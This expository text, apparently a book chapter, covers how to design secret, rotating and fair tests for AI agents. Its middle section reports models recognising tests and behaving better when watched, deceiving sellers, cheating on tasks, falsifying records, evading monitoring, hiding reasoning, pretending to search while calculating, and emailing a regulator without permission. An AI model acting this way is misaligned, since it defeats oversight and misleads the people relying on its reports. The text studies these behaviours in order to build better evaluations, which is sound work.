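### When to replace a scenario

Testers can replace scenarios on a fixed schedule, after a certain number of uses, or when results on old and new scenarios start to differ. The best choice depends on how information leaks.

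Replacing questions on a schedule suits public tests, because public questions can enter training data whether or not anyone uses the test. LiveBench takes many of its questions from recent material such as math competitions, research papers and news articles. It replaces a sixth of its questions each month, so if a model's training data ends three months before the test, half of the questions may be old enough to be in that data. A model that solves 60% of unseen questions and 90% of those it has seen would then score 75%. A separate score for the newest sixth would be closer to the model's 60% on unseen questions.

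How often a secret question has been used matters more than how old it is. Makers of computerized exams learned this when they began choosing each question based on the candidate's earlier answers. The most informative questions kept coming up, so candidates could pass them on to later candidates. In 1994, the test-preparation company Kaplan sent employees to take the computerized GRE, an American admission exam for graduate schools, and memorize questions. Kaplan showed the results to the exam's maker, Educational Testing Service, which temporarily suspended the computerized exam, offered it on fewer days afterward and sued Kaplan.

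Exposure control limits how many candidates see a question. In a method Sympson and Hetter proposed in 1985, the computer sometimes skips a question it has selected and moves on to the next best one. If the computer selects a question for 60% of candidates and the limit is 20%, it presents the question only a third of the times it selects it. The exam's makers find the right probability for each question by simulating many candidates.

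Suppose 20 people each see 20% of the question pool and remember half of what they see. Together they can reconstruct 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of the pool. Limiting each person to 5% of the pool reduces this to 40%, but a 30-question exam then needs a pool of at least 600 questions instead of 150. A company's servers record everything, so 20 test runs at the 5% limit would reveal 64% of the pool.

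A marketplace tester can likewise give each developer a different random selection. If each test uses 60 scenarios and the tester retires a scenario after three uses, it needs an average of 20 new ones per test. A run in a trustworthy enclave could count as less than a full use, since the developer sees only the score.

Replacing hidden scenarios only when results on old and new ones diverge avoids discarding good scenarios, but it catches leaks late. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,300 old and 1,300 new scenarios, and by then the tester may already have published several inflated scores. It is better to replace scenarios based on age or use and keep the comparison as a check for unexpected leaks. The tester can also retire a single scenario early if new agents suddenly pass it far more often than other scenarios that used to be equally hard.

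### Keeping scores comparable

Replacing scenarios makes it harder to tell whether agents have improved or the test has become easier. Exam makers deal with this through equating, which converts scores on one version of a test to the scale of another. One method uses anchors, which are questions that appear in both versions.

Suppose a spring and an autumn test share 200 anchor scenarios, and the rest are different.

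| | Spring agents | Autumn agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor scenarios | 60% | 68% | +8 points |
| Other scenarios | 70% | 72% | +2 points |

The autumn agents scored 8 points higher than the spring agents on the anchors but only 2 points higher on the rest. If skill affects both groups of scenarios equally, the new scenarios are 6 points harder. An agent that scores 74% on them would have scored about 80% on the spring ones.

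Anchors are the scenarios most likely to leak because they have to stay in use. If leaks account for 5 of the 8 points, the agents have improved by only 3, and the new scenarios are only 1 point harder. The tester would then add 5 points too many to every autumn score, including those of developers who had never seen an anchor.

Frozen agents offer a way around this. A person who takes two versions of an exam may tire or learn from the first, but a frozen agent can take both without changing. Suppose ten such agents average 70% on the old scenarios, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and 64% on the new ones, with a standard deviation of 10. Linear equating matches both the averages and the spreads:

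old-scale score = 70 + (8/10) × (new score − 64).

A new score of 74% corresponds to 78% on the old scale, whereas adding 6 points would give 80%. The frozen agents should predate both sets of scenarios, as they should when a tester measures inflation.

Testers also have to handle changes in the mix of questions and the scoring rule. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons in May 2026. These chats contained longer and harder prompts. Voters also favored the answer on the left, so Arena added a correction for that bias. In September, it changed how it scored agents' responses to users' corrections and planned to publish past results under the new method. Testers can rescore past results only if they have kept the original records.

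### Fresh scenarios from a familiar distribution

When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters. It does suggest that examples of what users ask and which answers win can help a model on other similar questions.

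In the marketplace, too, a developer can learn the kinds of scenario the tester uses. If the tester writes 50 new scenarios a month from the same 100 kinds of disturbance, and the developer sees them after scoring, the developer will have seen about 39% of the kinds after one month and 95% after six. As with programming problems, dating the scenarios doesn't help, because a new scenario can be of an old kind. Truong and colleagues' bound for repeated tests describes the same gradual learning.

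Comparing old and new scenarios won't reveal this learning, just as it doesn't reveal training on the test task. If the 100 kinds leave out something that matters in use, the tester has to add new kinds, for example from recent complaints. These additions make equating unreliable because the two versions no longer measure the same thing. The tester can publish one equated score for a stable core of kinds, which shows progress over time, and a separate score for the newest kinds, which shows how the agent handles situations its developer had less chance to prepare for.

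## Testing systems that can tell a test from real use

An agent can recognize even an entirely new kind of scenario as a test. A hidden seller in the marketplace may have a new name and a new way to cheat, but if the payment service confirms every transfer instantly, the agent may work out that no real money is moving. If it then behaves more carefully than it does with customers, its score is misleading, and secrecy, random seeds and rotation can't correct the score.

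Take an agent that deceives sellers in 4% of real cases. It recognizes 75% of test scenarios and behaves well in all of those, and in the rest it behaves as it does in use. The test then shows a deception rate of

0.75 × 0% + 0.25 × 4% = 1%.

Running more scenarios would make the 1% estimate more precise, but it would still be too low. With 100 scenarios, the tester has a 37% chance of seeing no deception at all, compared with 2% if the agent never recognized a test. A tester who knew the recognition rate could recover the true 4% by dividing 1% by 0.25, the share of tests the agent doesn't recognize. But the result depends heavily on the recognition rate. With the same 1% measured in testing, the true rate in use would be 2% if the agent recognized half of the tests and 10% if it recognized nine-tenths.

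The correction also assumes that recognition makes the agent behave well. An agent that treats the simulation as a game might deceive sellers in 10% of the scenarios it recognizes. The test would then show a deception rate of 8.5%, more than twice the real rate.

### Where the difference in behavior comes from

A developer can program a system to behave differently in tests, as American regulators accused Volkswagen of doing. Testers may find the code responsible by inspecting the software, and they may avoid triggering it by buying access through ordinary customer accounts.

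Training can have the same effect without anyone intending it. If a developer teaches an agent honesty in a simulator where every seller writes short, formal messages, the agent may learn to be honest only with sellers who write that way, even if it has no concept of a test. Because no line of code spells out this behavior, the tester has to vary the style of the messages and see whether the agent stays honest.

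A language model can also use reasoning to tell a test from real use. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and for some, this text includes comments that a situation looks contrived and conclusions about what a grader would reward, which the models then act on.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI shows that ordinary training can make models reason more often about being tested. Researchers took versions of the model o3 from a stage that used reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities, before any safety training, and ran them on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Over this stage, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the stage included no training on such tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so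 the model had not started mentioning alignment tests everywhere. These figures come from one training run, but OpenAI reports that newer runs also increased models' reasoning about grading and oversight.

### Asking a model whether it was a test

The most direct way to measure how well a model recognizes tests is to show it transcripts and ask whether each comes from a test or real use. Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

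In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell a test from real use, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). Needham's team tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The models scored up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Li and colleagues tested 12 newer models on 746 transcripts, and these scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

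Hiding a test's content does little to keep a system from recognizing it as a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, but 98.9% and 99.5% of the transcripts from two private tests, about the same as for public ones. In its reasoning, the model cited obvious signs, such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py. Disguising these signs may help only for a while, because *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) argues that larger models rely less on format and more on context.

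The score depends on which real transcripts are used. All six models that Li and colleagues compared judged real conversations with Claude models more lifelike than those with GPT or Gemini models, so using mostly Claude conversations as the real examples will change the score. Asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test can also make it suspicious. An AUROC is unaffected if suspicion rises equally for every transcript, but it can't correct for a model that hides its ability to tell tests from real use. A model that answers correctly when asked also might not have considered the question unprompted.

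The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares three groups of transcripts to find out what lets a model recognize a test. The first group contains staff members' real use of the programming agent Claude Code, the second repeats tasks from that use inside the institute's test software, and the third puts opportunities for sabotage into the same software. A model that can tell the first group from the second is recognizing the software, while one that can tell the second from the third is recognizing the task. The institute notes that recognition of the task may be unavoidable, because a model could reasonably doubt that anyone would give it such a high-stakes task in real use.

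### Reading a model's reasoning and internal state

Researchers can also count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested. The rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts even a hesitant remark that a scenario feels simulated, but not every use of the word "test". Such counts give a lower bound on how often a model recognizes a test, since it can do so without mentioning it.

A falling count is therefore hard to interpret. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, a model under pressure could falsify safety records. Late in the training stage described above, the model misbehaved in 95.2% of runs and reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.9%. For the released version of o3, the figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or just stopped writing down its reasoning about grading or oversight. The problem may be growing,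 since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning.

A researcher with access to a model's internal numbers can train a probe, a simple formula for predicting from those numbers whether the model is reading a test or a real request. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes separated the two in all six open-weight models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the difference, so researchers also alter the model's internal state to see whether its behavior changes. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an experiment in which suppressing the internal signs of being tested made the model more willing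 to help people misuse it but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even with those signs suppressed, the model misbehaved less than two unaltered older Claude models.

Anthropic reported in the system card for a later model, Mythos 5, that the model's recognition of tests was significant and not always put into words. In the November card for Mythos 5.2, an automated judge found internal signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model took the situation for a test and let this shape a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives almost no information about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without knowing this, a reader can't use the 43% to correct the model's safety scores.

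### When recognition changes behavior

An experimenter can measure the effect on behavior by changing only what the model is told about the test. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It may also understate the effect, because Fable 5.2 could have recognized some of the runs as tests without the line.

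Fable 5.2 had looked exceptionally honest on peralice's other tasks, which deliberately tempted models to cheat. Its average cheating rate was about 10%, compared with roughly 30% for the next best model. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, so a tester who relied on the deliberate temptations would have overestimated its honesty.

Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports an experiment in which ten mostly older models faced everyday dilemmas under a rule. The models followed the rule about 5 to 50 percentage points more often, depending on the model, when told that their answers might be monitored.

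Models that recognize a test don't always behave better in it. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of respecting warnings and in similar real tasks from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 points. The models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. They succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they correctly guessed that the test was about warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the genuine warning for a trick. The real tasks matched the test only approximately, so recognition may not explain the whole difference.

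A safety method can also look better than it is if models recognize the tests. In 2025, OpenAI announced that a new kind of training reduced covert rule-breaking by o3 from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests, but warned that better recognition of tests might have distorted the result. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, some of the alignment training in the project with Apollo at least doubled recognition. For recognition alone to explain the 30-fold drop, the trained model would have to recognize at least 97% of the tests and behave well in all of those. That is a strong assumption, although GPT-5.2 later identified nearly all of its tests when asked.

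### Rebuilding tests from real conversations

If a model can recognize artificial scenarios as tests, a tester can start from real conversations instead. Williams and colleagues took old ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the rebuilt conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for real traffic.

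When a type of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, forecasts from the rebuilt conversations also got the direction of the change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a conventional set of difficult prompts. But the forecasts of actual rates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

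This method raises considerable privacy concerns because the tester needs people's conversations. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from customers who allowed OpenAI to improve its models with them, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Each exclusion protects someone but makes the sample less representative. Outside testers have no access to these records. They can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but forecasts based on it were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

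The tester also can't control what happens in the test. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of 1 million, while an artificial scenario can provoke it directly. And since the method replaces only one reply, it can't show how the user would have reacted to the new one.

### Making tools and partners more realistic

Testing an agent that edits files or sends payments requires tools that respond to its actions, but connecting an untested agent to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools' responses in rebuilt Codex sessions. A judging model then tried to pick the real session from each pair of real and imitated sessions. At first, it chose the imitation in 11.6% of cases. This rose to 49.5% once the imitating model could consult the original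 session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. Guessing would give 50%, so the judge could no longer reliably tell them apart.

This realism required detailed records of OpenAI employees' work, which a company would be unlikely to give an outside tester. According to Infobae, OpenAI also warns that even rebuilt real conversations can look artificial if the simulated tool responses contradict one another.

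Invented scenarios are harder to disguise. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used an auditing program in which one language model plays the user and the tools. At each turn, that model drafted four versions of its next message, and a copy of the tested model criticized them and chose the most realistic. The tested model then compared each finished transcript with a real one. The table shows how often it rated the test as more realistic.

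| Tested model | Ordinary simulated test | With revised messages |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Realism therefore lowers recognition, but none of the four models came close to 50%. Running the tested model inside the software that programmers use also helped in coding tests, raising the figure from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but only from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5.

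The revised messages took more computing and strayed further from the intended scenario. They also changed which misbehavior appeared. The original scenarios presented GPT-5.5 with blatant wrongdoing and nobody to report it to, which provoked it into drastic steps such as emailing a regulator without permission. The realistic versions rarely created such situations, so GPT-5.5 looked safer. Sonnet 4.6 looked worse because it went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work that it had refused when they were blunt. A tester who makes a scenario more realistic therefore can't attribute the whole change in score to the model recognizing the test less often.

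### Watching the system after release

Testers who monitor real use don't need to disguise a test. In the marketplace example, checking 200 real cases would be enough to cast serious doubt on the test result of 1%. If the true rate is 4%, the tester has about a 90% chance of finding at least five deceptions, compared with 5% if the rate is 1%. These figures assume the monitor catches every deception and raises no false alarms.

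OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra whenever people outside the company use it with tools, and says this takes significant computing power. The monitor has to process customers' work, which some customers will not want, and it may detect harm only after it has happened. Astra also sometimes evaded monitoring in tests that pushed it to do so. A model might also behave well only where it expects to be monitored, so misbehavior with unmonitored customers could go undetected.

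Testers can turn the failures that monitoring finds into new tests. OpenAI did this after incidents with a model built for long tasks, and reports that better results on these tests led to safer behavior in real use. But if a developer keeps training a model until it passes such tests, the remaining failures may be the ones monitors don't catch.

### Why simulated markets are easy to recognize

A simulated market gives an agent many more chances to notice that it is being tested than a single conversation does. If each message from a simulated trader has a 2% chance of containing a sign that the market isn't real, an agent that reads 50 messages will see at least one such sign with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the chance per message is cut to 0.5%, the probability is still about 22%. Agents that can write to one another can also share their suspicions, so one message containing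 such a sign may affect the whole run.

Replaying real conversations works poorly for testing a negotiating agent. A recorded seller who rejected $200 can't respond when a new agent offers $230 and free delivery. The tester has to invent the reply, and after a few rounds most of the conversation is invented. Keeping the trading partners secret from the developer doesn't solve the problem if they all write like the same language model.

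That sign may become less informative as more real buyers and sellers use agents. Until then, a tester can compare runs with simulated and human partners, as with any background population. If the agent behaves differently with people, it may have recognized the simulated partners, or the simulated partners may negotiate differently from people. A separate model that classifies the agent's reasoning in both sets of runs would help distinguish these explanations, but it can only classify the reasoning the agent writes down.

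Frequent problems are another clue that an agent is being tested. If one real order in 200 goes wrong, an agent that meets a dishonest seller in every second order has good reason to suspect a test. At the realistic rate, a tester would need about 20,000 orders to include 100 problems, compared with 200 orders at the higher rate. To save money, the tester can run only a small part of the test at the realistic rate and check whether the agent handles the same problems differently there.

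## Making a secret test fair and open to challenge

A hidden test can be realistic and free of leaks but still treat a developer unfairly. Suppose a tester announces that a shopping agent failed 40% of the hidden scenarios and advises marketplaces not to admit it. The developer can't see what the agent did wrong, outsiders can't repeat the test, and a rival may have had help.

A tester can publish the standard and keep the scenarios secret, just as a learner driver knows the traffic rules before the driving test but not the route. This answers a developer's possible objection that nobody should have to meet a standard they don't know, unless a scenario requires something that doesn't follow from the published standard. Hidden tests for coding models have often included such requirements.

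Outsiders also have to take the result on trust until the tester releases the scenarios, which it can do once they are out of use. In the meantime, the tester can let a second laboratory repeat the test in confidence. Some tests need no secrets. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a set of 68 unsolved mathematical problems, which have no answer key to leak. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. This works only where a machine can check the answer, and only if the Lean translation of the problem is correct. Epoch had an AI translate 18 of the 68 and warns that there may be errors.

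Errors in a hidden test can survive because few people see it. Publishing the test doesn't guarantee that anyone will find them, though. SWE-bench Verified stayed in use for well over a year with faulty tests that anyone could read. A tester can pay reviewers to check a hidden test confidentially, but that review won't happen unless the tester arranges it.

The most serious suspicion is that the tester favors one developer by passing it scenarios or choosing harder ones for its competitors. To address this, the tester can disclose who pays for the test and who has seen it, and choose scenarios by a method that nobody controls. Publishing everything would also prevent such favoritism, but it would help whichever developer can spend the most on tuning to the test.

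### FrontierMath and its sponsor

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of mostly unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed confidentiality agreements, and many people assumed that no AI company would see them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved 25% of the problems, when the previous best was 2%. The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed out that Epoch had not publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support until that day.

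Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 still in preparation, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role publicly. Epoch acknowledged that many contributors had not known about the arrangement and that it should have told them more.

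In a reply to the forum post, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. OpenAI said it had not used the problems to guide o3's development. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model independently.

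Critics replied that a company that promises not to train on the problems can still use them to compare versions of a model during development, which can also inflate the score. The economist Paul Romer argues in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that withholding only the solutions achieves little, because OpenAI could pay other mathematicians to solve the problems. Its rivals couldn't prepare in the same way because they had no access to the problems.

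Romer was right that a problem shown to one company is not properly hidden, but wrong to predict that OpenAI would never let Epoch test o3. Epoch tested the version released in April 2025, which scored about 10%. That doesn't show that OpenAI's own figure of 25% was false. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better software around the model, more computing or a different selection of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. Still, anyone who relied on OpenAI's figure would have expected the released model to do far better than it did in Epoch's test.

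### What the held-out problems show

Epoch later added 50 harder problems, called Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had exclusive access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, and Epoch held out the other 20 completely. In the easier tiers, OpenAI had all 290 private problems but only 237 of the solutions. The table compares scores on the two groups. The GPT-5.2 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

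| Model and problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch sees no evidence of overfitting in the first row and says neither GPT-5.4 Pro difference is statistically significant. But these samples are too small to rule out a substantial advantage. In the last row, the margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 15 points either way, so the data are compatible with inflation of anywhere from 0 to 25 points.

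The Tier 4 results have a different weakness. Both models did much better on the held-out problems, which OpenAI had never received, and this suggests that those problems are easier. If so, some inflation of the scores on the other 28 could go unnoticed. Epoch could check whether the held-out problems are easier by running other companies' models on both groups, because those models had no special access to either.

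OpenAI's access has not kept it in first place. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected benchmark in June 2026, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems in its FrontierMath benchmark. It could regrade old answers to one because the fault was in the grading program, but it had to rerun the leading models on the other because the problem itself was faulty. In May, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems.

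After human review, Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Every model's score rose, but the ranking stayed similar, so buyers who had used the old scores to choose the best model would mostly have chosen well. The old scores were a poor guide, however, to how much mathematics models could do. If correct answers to the faulty problems had all been marked wrong, a perfect model could have scored only 58%.

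Secrecy probably helped these errors survive, because few mathematicians could see the problems. But Epoch had also misstated one of its ten public problems, and nobody corrected it until January, although several models had been answering the misstated version correctly. The AI-assisted review shows that a tester can now find many errors without publishing the test. Epoch would have had only weaker models for such a review earlier, but it could have paid more people to solve each problem independently.

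### Detroit Edison's aptitude tests

The U.S. Supreme Court considered secret tests in *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979). In 1971, ten employees at a Michigan power plant applied for six jobs maintaining its instruments. All ten failed an aptitude test, and the company filled the jobs from outside the group. Their union argued that the test was unfair and asked to see it.

The company supplied sample questions, scores without names, and studies of how well the test predicted job performance. It refused to release the test, the answer sheets or named scores. Later, it offered to show the test and answer sheets to a psychologist chosen by the union, but the union declined. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces American labor law, then ordered the company to give everything directly to the union, on condition that the union kept the test secret.

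The Court rejected this order by five votes to four. The test was useful only if applicants couldn't prepare for it, and the justices doubted that a court could punish the union for breaking the conditions. They also held, by six to three, that the company could require employees' consent before releasing their scores by name. In dissent, Justice White argued that the union had good reasons to keep the test secret, and that having to pay a psychologist might discourage it from checking the test.

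The company had lost the chance to dispute that the test was relevant, so the argument was about who should receive it. The Court did not decide that an employer may keep a test from everyone. The company's offer to give the test to a psychologist is a sensible model for AI tests, particularly if the tester pays the expert, which would answer White's objection about cost.

Meanwhile, an arbitrator who had not seen the questions concluded from the company's statistics that the passing score of 10.3 was too high and that applicants who scored between 9.3 and 10.3 deserved another chance. One of the three applicants in that range got a promotion. People can therefore use published evidence about a test to find a bad threshold, but not to find a badly worded question.

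### New York's truth-in-testing law

New York's legislature gave more weight to test takers. Its 1979 law, which covers admission exams for colleges and professional schools, followed lobbying by consumer and civil-rights groups, according to Education Week (1990). Exam makers had to give the state their tests and their studies of validity and fairness. Test takers could obtain their questions, their own answers and the correct answers.

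Supporters of releasing test questions said it would let students challenge mistakes. Daniel Lowen, a Florida student, did so in 1981, after the College Board had begun to release questions. One geometry question asked how many faces remain when two pyramids are joined. The official answer was seven, but Lowen showed that some faces line up and merge, leaving five. The exam's makers raised about 240,000 scores.

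Disclosed questions are hard to use again, and medical colleges argued that New York's disclosure law violated their copyright. A federal court agreed in January 1990. An appeals court overturned that judgment the next year because whether disclosure was fair use depended on disputed facts. Other exam makers said the law forced them to offer fewer test dates. In Education Week's *Test-Makers File Challenge to N.Y. Disclosure Law* (1990), the consumer advocate Blair Horner replied that they had cut the dates to punish the state.

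The current law is a compromise that lets an exam maker reuse some questions but not keep them secret forever. Under New York State Senate's *Disclosure of test contents*, the exam maker files the questions, answers and scoring rules within 30 days of releasing results. The version on FindLaw lets it choose in advance which test dates this applies to, and it can hold back other tests for up to three years before filing them. LegalFix adds that the filings are public records and that makers of exams with fewer than 2,000 takers a year in New York need to disclose only one version every three years.

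### Athletes' whereabouts

French athletes and their unions challenged unannounced drug tests in *National Federation of Sportspersons' Associations and Unions (FNASS) and Others v. France* (2018) at the European Court of Human Rights. Athletes in France's testing pool had to report their whereabouts, even on holiday, under rules much like WADA's. Three breaches of these rules within 18 months led to a penalty.

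The judges accepted that this seriously affected athletes' private and family lives. They weighed this against athletes' health, the influence of professionals on young people, fair competition and the short time many drugs remain detectable. They also considered the safeguards, which were that each registration lasted a year, although the agency could renew it, and that athletes could challenge both their inclusion and any penalty in court. The athletes had not shown that testing only at training grounds would be enough. The court unanimously found no violation of their right to private life.

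The judges attributed the low number of positive tests at least partly to deterrence, but this part of their reasoning is weak because tests that miss most doping would also produce a low number. The decision is still useful for other testers. France could keep the day of a test secret because the duties, penalties and means of appeal were public.

### The Java compatibility dispute

A tester can also be unfair by attaching conditions to the test. Java programs are meant to run unchanged on different computers, so Java's creator, Sun Microsystems, required makers of other versions to pass a set of tests called the Java Compatibility Kit. Makers ran the tests themselves, but they needed a license from Sun that included confidentiality terms.

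The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes free software, wanted a license to use Sun's compatibility test kit on Harmony, its own version of Java. In an open letter in April 2007, it objected that Sun's terms would restrict how people could use Harmony. Apache argued that this conflicted with open-source principles and with Sun's own promises about Java. Without the kit, Apache couldn't show that Harmony was compatible or get the legal rights that came with passing. Sun kept the restriction, and so did Oracle, which bought Sun in 2010. Apache resigned from Java's executive committee that December and ended Harmony in 2011.

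Sun had good reason to insist on testing, because incompatible versions of Java would break people's programs, and it had sued Microsoft over this in 1997. But that reason doesn't justify limiting what people may do with a version that passes. The secrecy was not Apache's main complaint, but it was hardly necessary, since a published specification determined the right results, as with Ada compilers. Oracle later gave the tests for Java EE, a set of standards for business software, to the Eclipse Foundation, which made them open source.

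A marketplace tester can avoid such disputes by offering every developer the same written terms and attaching no conditions unrelated to the test. It can also copy the Java rule that let a maker challenge a test as faulty. If the challenge succeeded, the test stopped counting for everyone.

### A draw that anyone can check

Suppose a marketplace tester has 500 hidden scenarios and tests an agent on 20 of them. The developer suspects that the tester will pick the hardest 20 or rewrite some after seeing the agent. The tester can rule out both with a cryptographic digest, the same kind of fingerprint that a secure enclave calculates for its software. Nobody can reconstruct a file from its digest.

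1. The tester publishes the standard, the range of situations that scenarios can cover and the scoring rule.
2. It numbers the scenarios from 1 to 500 and attaches a long random number, called a salt, to each one. It then publishes the 500 digests.
3. The developer hands over a frozen agent and publishes a digest of it.
4. Both sides agree on a future public random number. NIST, for example, runs a service that publishes a new one every minute. A published program turns that number into 20 different scenario numbers.
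5. The tester runs the 20 scenarios, records everything and immediately gives the developer a digest of the record, so that nobody can edit it later.
6. When it retires these scenarios, the tester publishes them with their salts. Anyone can then recompute the 20 digests and repeat the draw.
7. An independent laboratory can rerun the frozen agent, in confidence before the scenarios are public or openly afterward.

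In symbols, the digest of scenario i is

dᵢ = H(i, sᵢ, xᵢ),

where H is the digest function, sᵢ the salt and xᵢ the text of the scenario. Separate digests let the tester reveal 20 scenarios without revealing the other 480.

Without the public random number, a dishonest tester could pick scenarios that make an agent look worse. If an agent fails 100 of the 500 scenarios, a fair draw of 20 contains four failures on average. A tester who knew which ones it failed could make 100 private draws and publish the worst, which would contain at least eight failures about 95% of the time. The agent's pass rate would then drop from 80% to 60% or less. The tester could also get a new draw by falsely claiming that a run had crashed, so it has to report abandoned runs and repeat them with the same scenarios.

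The procedure shows that the tester fixed the list in advance and didn't choose which scenarios were drawn, but not that the scenarios are sensible or that nobody passed them to a favored developer. Digests would not have revealed OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, so the tester also has to publish who has seen the list.

### Why the digests need salts

The salts matter because a developer can guess scenarios. Suppose the published format combines 100 kinds of disturbance, 50 phones, 20 prices and 365 days, which allows 36.5 million scenarios. Without salts, a developer can compute the digest of every possible scenario and look for matches among the published digests. At 10 million digests per second, this takes less than four seconds and reveals all 500 secret scenarios.

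One unsalted digest for the whole list is safer only if the list is hard to guess. A tester might use 500 consecutive seeds starting from one of about 4.3 billion numbers. A developer who tried every starting point at the same speed would find the right one in about seven minutes.

With a 256-bit salt, the developer would also have to guess one of about 10⁷⁷ numbers for each scenario. Each scenario must have its own salt, because the tester reveals the salt when it retires the scenario. If all 500 scenarios shared a salt, publishing the first 20 would reveal it, and the developer could guess the other 480 as easily as if there were no salt.

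### Appeals while the scenarios are still in use

A developer may want to appeal before the tester can release the scenarios. The right procedure depends on what the developer thinks went wrong.

If a developer suspects that a scenario is faulty, a panel bound by confidentiality agreements can review it. The panel members have no stake in any developer, and the developer and the tester may each choose one of them. The developer explains how its agent should behave under the published standard. The panel then reads the scenario, the record of the run and the grading rule, and reports whether the grade follows from the standard. For example, it might find that the grader demanded a complaint within 24 hours when the standard required only a refund. If the panel finds such a fault, the tester has to correct the scores of every developer who faced that scenario, not only the one who appealed.

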